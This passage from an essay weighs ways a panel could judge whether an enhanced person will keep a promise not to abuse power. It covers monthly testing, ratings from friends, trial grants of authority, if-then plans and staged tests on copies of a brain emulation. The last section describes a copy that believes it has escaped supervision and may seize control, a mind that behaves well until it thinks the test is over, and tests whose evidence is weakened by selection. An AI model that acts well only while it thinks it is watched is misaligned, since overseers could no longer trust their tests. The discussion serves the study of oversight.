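Suppose the panel tests an enhanced person on the first of every month and she changes her mind on a random day. On average, about two weeks will pass before the next test. That leaves the panel plenty of time to respond if she needs a year to do anything irreversible, but the test will probably come too late if she needs only an afternoon. So the time between tests should be shorter than the time she would need to do irreversible harm, and the panel must still be able to stop her when she fails. The detector can't provide either of these, and both become harder as her abilities grow.

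### Asking people who know her

Most people assume they know themselves better than their friends do. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviors, such as arguing, reading and talking in a group. For every behavior except laughing, the residents thought people would judge themselves considerably more accurately than they would judge others they knew well.

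Vazire and Mehl asked 80 students to rate how much they engaged in various behaviors compared with the average person, and up to three friends, parents or partners rated each student too. For four days, the students wore a small recorder that captured 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, without showing when it was on. Across the 20 behaviors that the recordings measured well enough, the students' ratings and the other people's ratings were equally accurate, each with an average correlation of 0.26 with what the students actually did. A single friend's ratings were almost as accurate (0.23) as the group's. The two kinds of rating also often predicted behavior independently, so a panel would learn more by asking both the candidate and her friends than by asking either alone.

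A correlation of 0.26 is modest, and four days of recordings may have been too short to show how someone usually behaves. Other studies favor observers more clearly. Vazire and Mehl cite a group exercise in management in which participants' ratings of each other agreed more closely with psychologists' ratings (0.84) than their self-ratings did (0.58). According to Dunning, roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last better than the student does, and peers' ratings predict early promotion in the Navy better than officers' self-ratings do. In one of the voting studies, strangers who knew five facts about a student's attitude to an election predicted whether she would vote almost as well as she did (0.48 versus 0.51).

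In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire suggests that people are better judges of their own inner states, such as how anxious they are, while those who know them well are better judges of their outward behavior, such as how assertive they are. If this is right, the panel should ask the candidate how she feels about power and her colleagues how she uses it. Her colleagues' answers bear more directly on loyalty, because loyalty is about conduct. Personality researchers seldom ask for ratings from others, a method Connelly and Ones (2010) call "dramatically underutilized" in *An Other Perspective on Personality*.

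Unlike researchers, the panel can use the perfect detector on the observers. A friend who exaggerates to help the candidate, or a rival who wants to ruin her chances, would fail. The detector would not catch a friend who sincerely thinks too well of her, so the panel should pick the observers itself, whereas Vazire and Mehl's students picked their own. It should include people who have worked under the candidate and seen how she treats those who can't do much for her.

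They should also have known her for a long time. Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013), in *This Examined Life*, review studies in which people with inflated views of themselves made a good first impression but were seen negatively after repeated contact. The students in London who kept overrating their overconfident classmates had known them for only six weeks, so perhaps they needed longer. Tenney and colleagues also describe studies in which confident job applicants did well at first but lost ground when they turned out to have overrated their abilities.

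Tenney and colleagues also used the Austin recordings to score each student's self-knowledge by comparing her pattern of self-ratings with her pattern of behavior. Friends and relatives reported better relationships with the students who scored higher. A panel could give candidates the same kind of test, which would check self-knowledge more directly than anything tried so far. However, a candidate could score well by knowing how much she laughs and argues, and still not know why she wants to be enhanced.

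An even simpler way to use other people's judgment is to ask each finalist what share of the other finalists will keep the promise, since Epley and Dunning's students predicted each other's good behavior better than their own. If the finalists sincerely say about 70% for the others and 95% for themselves, 70% is probably the better estimate for each of them. This figure can't show which of them will break their word, because it describes the group.

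None of these observers, though, has seen the candidate with abilities that nobody around her can match.

### Small grants of real power

The panel could create a little of that situation before enhancement by giving a candidate real authority for a year, perhaps over a budget, appointments and confidential files, with little supervision. It could then see how she used the authority and whether she gave it back on time. This would test whether she resists temptation and whether she was right about her motives.

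She should predict her own conduct beforehand. If she says she will consult her colleagues on every large decision but then consults them on only half, the panel learns how much to discount her other predictions, and she may learn this too.

The more often disloyal people would also behave well for a year, the less a good year should reassure the panel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of the loyal candidates and 70% of the disloyal ones get through the year without abusing their authority. For someone who has already passed the lie detector, a good year raises the chance of loyalty from 73% to about 78%, while a bad one lowers it to about 31%. The trial is therefore much more useful for deciding whom to reject than whom to trust.

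The 70% would include people who behaved well because they hoped for something larger. After the year, the panel can ask the candidate whether she held back because she thought somebody might be checking, and the perfect detector will expose any lie. Together, a trial and a lie detector would catch more people than either would alone, although someone who has never admitted to herself why she behaved well would still get through.

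The trial also shows only that she can resist a temptation of a certain size. If she keeps her word when breaking it would bring her $100,000, she values keeping it at least that much, but perhaps not much more. The panel could raise the stakes in steps and, if the enhancement can be done in stages, repeat the trial after each one. But no trial can cover the last step, from the largest trial the panel can safely run to power it can't take back. The earlier steps are risky too, because they give her real authority, and real people suffer if she abuses it.

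### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, ties a specific situation to a specific action. For example, someone with the ordinary intention to eat better might form the plan "If I feel hungry in the office, then I will go out and buy a salad." Noticing the situation is meant to bring the action to mind, so that she does not have to remember her goal or argue with herself.

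A candidate might resolve, "If I am about to do something that nobody else can reverse, then I will tell the panel and wait two days." Such plans help people act on their intentions. They do little to reveal whether someone is loyal, although a candidate who can't name any situation in which her promise might be hard to keep has probably not thought about it enough.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 early tests and found that the plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. On the binomial display, that is like raising the success rate from 35% to 65%.

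Later estimates are mostly lower. A review of 642 tests by Sheeran and colleagues (2024) found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on what the researchers measured. The plans worked better when they had a true if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted to reach the goal. The strictly if-then plans averaged 0.43, but Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) point out in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* that these were tested largely in laboratory studies where the researchers supplied the plan. For children, *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

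Melum and Martiny-Huenger combined 12 comparisons, covering 2,399 adults, to test whether plans help people eat more fruit and vegetables outside the laboratory. They included only plans that named a noticeable situation and an action the person could take at once. People who made these plans reported eating about 0.29 of a portion more a day than people whom researchers had encouraged to eat better without one. Melum and Martiny-Huenger also describe an earlier review of healthy eating in which the effect size fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. An effect size of 0.12 is like raising the success rate from 47% to 53%.

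The plans might help the candidate more than these figures suggest, because she is highly motivated and could rehearse hers for years. But such plans mainly help people who forget, get distracted or follow an old habit, and an enhanced person who betrays the public is unlikely to have forgotten her promise. Her plans would help most with gradual abuses, where she might otherwise never notice that she was taking one more decision away from other people. They would fail if she saw the situation clearly and decided that they should not apply, or if neither she nor the panel had thought to include the dangerous situation in them.

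Candidates may not see the need for such help. Dunning describes an experiment in which people considered a service that offered savings tips and monitored their spending. They thought meeting their own budget depended on their intention to save, so the service would make almost no difference. It made people about 11 percentage points more likely to meet their budget, while people judging its effect on others predicted 17 points. The panel should therefore offer this kind of support to everyone, including candidates who say they don't need it.

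Institutions can also limit the harm an enhanced person could do in ways that don't depend on judging her motives, such as requiring several people to approve any irreversible action.

### Testing copies of a mind

With all of these methods, the panel still has to infer how the candidate would act with great power. If the enhanced person were a brain emulation running on a computer, the panel could come much closer to observing this. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. Testers could put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while watching what happens in the software, and then put a different copy to work.

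A staged situation could test a copy's motives, intentions and resistance to temptation together. If the copy believes it has escaped supervision and has a chance to seize control, its behavior shows whether all three are good enough. The testers don't need to ask it to predict anything. To address value drift, Shulman also proposes that working copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, with fresh copies from the saved state replacing them.

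If 1,000 copies faced 1,000 different temptations and none gave in, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the mind would give in to fewer than about 0.3% of temptations of that kind. But 1,000 copies in the same situation would mostly do the same thing, so the testers would learn little more than from testing one. The situations must also resemble the real ones, so the testers have to imagine the real ones and simulate them well enough to fool a mind that may be much cleverer than they are. A copy that suspects a test can behave well until it thinks the test is over. The perfect detector would help again, since the testers could ask each copy afterward whether it had believed its situation was real, and discard the result if it had not.

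Testers could also spoil the method by using it to improve the mind. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that does this to an emulation called Emma. Whenever she makes a bad choice in a staged situation, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. Eventually she passes nearly every test. Because the company has selected her for passing, her results are weaker evidence of how she would behave in situations it did not think to stage.

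Emma's story is mainly about the ethical problems with testing. She is as conscious and intelligent as a normal adult. The company deceives her into thinking she has escaped, puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether she stays loyal, watches her thoughts and deletes many versions of her. Bradley and Saad argue that each of these acts would seriously wrong a human being, and that the company can't plead self-defense, because it created the danger by creating her. They think developers should delay making such minds until they have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical testing is impossible.

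Consent might reduce the wrong. Emma never agreed to anything, but a candidate could agree before the scan to everything that would happen to her copies. Shulman's proposal depends on people who would accept deletion because other copies would carry on, and he thinks some people already hold views that would allow this. But a copy grieving for a child who never existed might want to withdraw its consent, and the testers could not tell it about the test without ending the test. Accepting only people willing to be deleted would also select for unusual views about death, and nobody knows what else goes with those views.

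The method would also be dangerous if it worked. Shulman warns that a government could copy one loyal mind billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force whose values never changed. That could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent, depending on whom the mind was loyal to. The copies would also share any flaw the testers had missed, so whatever made one fail would tend to make the others fail too.

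None of this is available yet, so a panel choosing among living people will have to work with only one copy of each person. Bradley and Saad report that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole nervous system of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, and that the simulations are still imperfect, though they think advances in AI could speed up the work.
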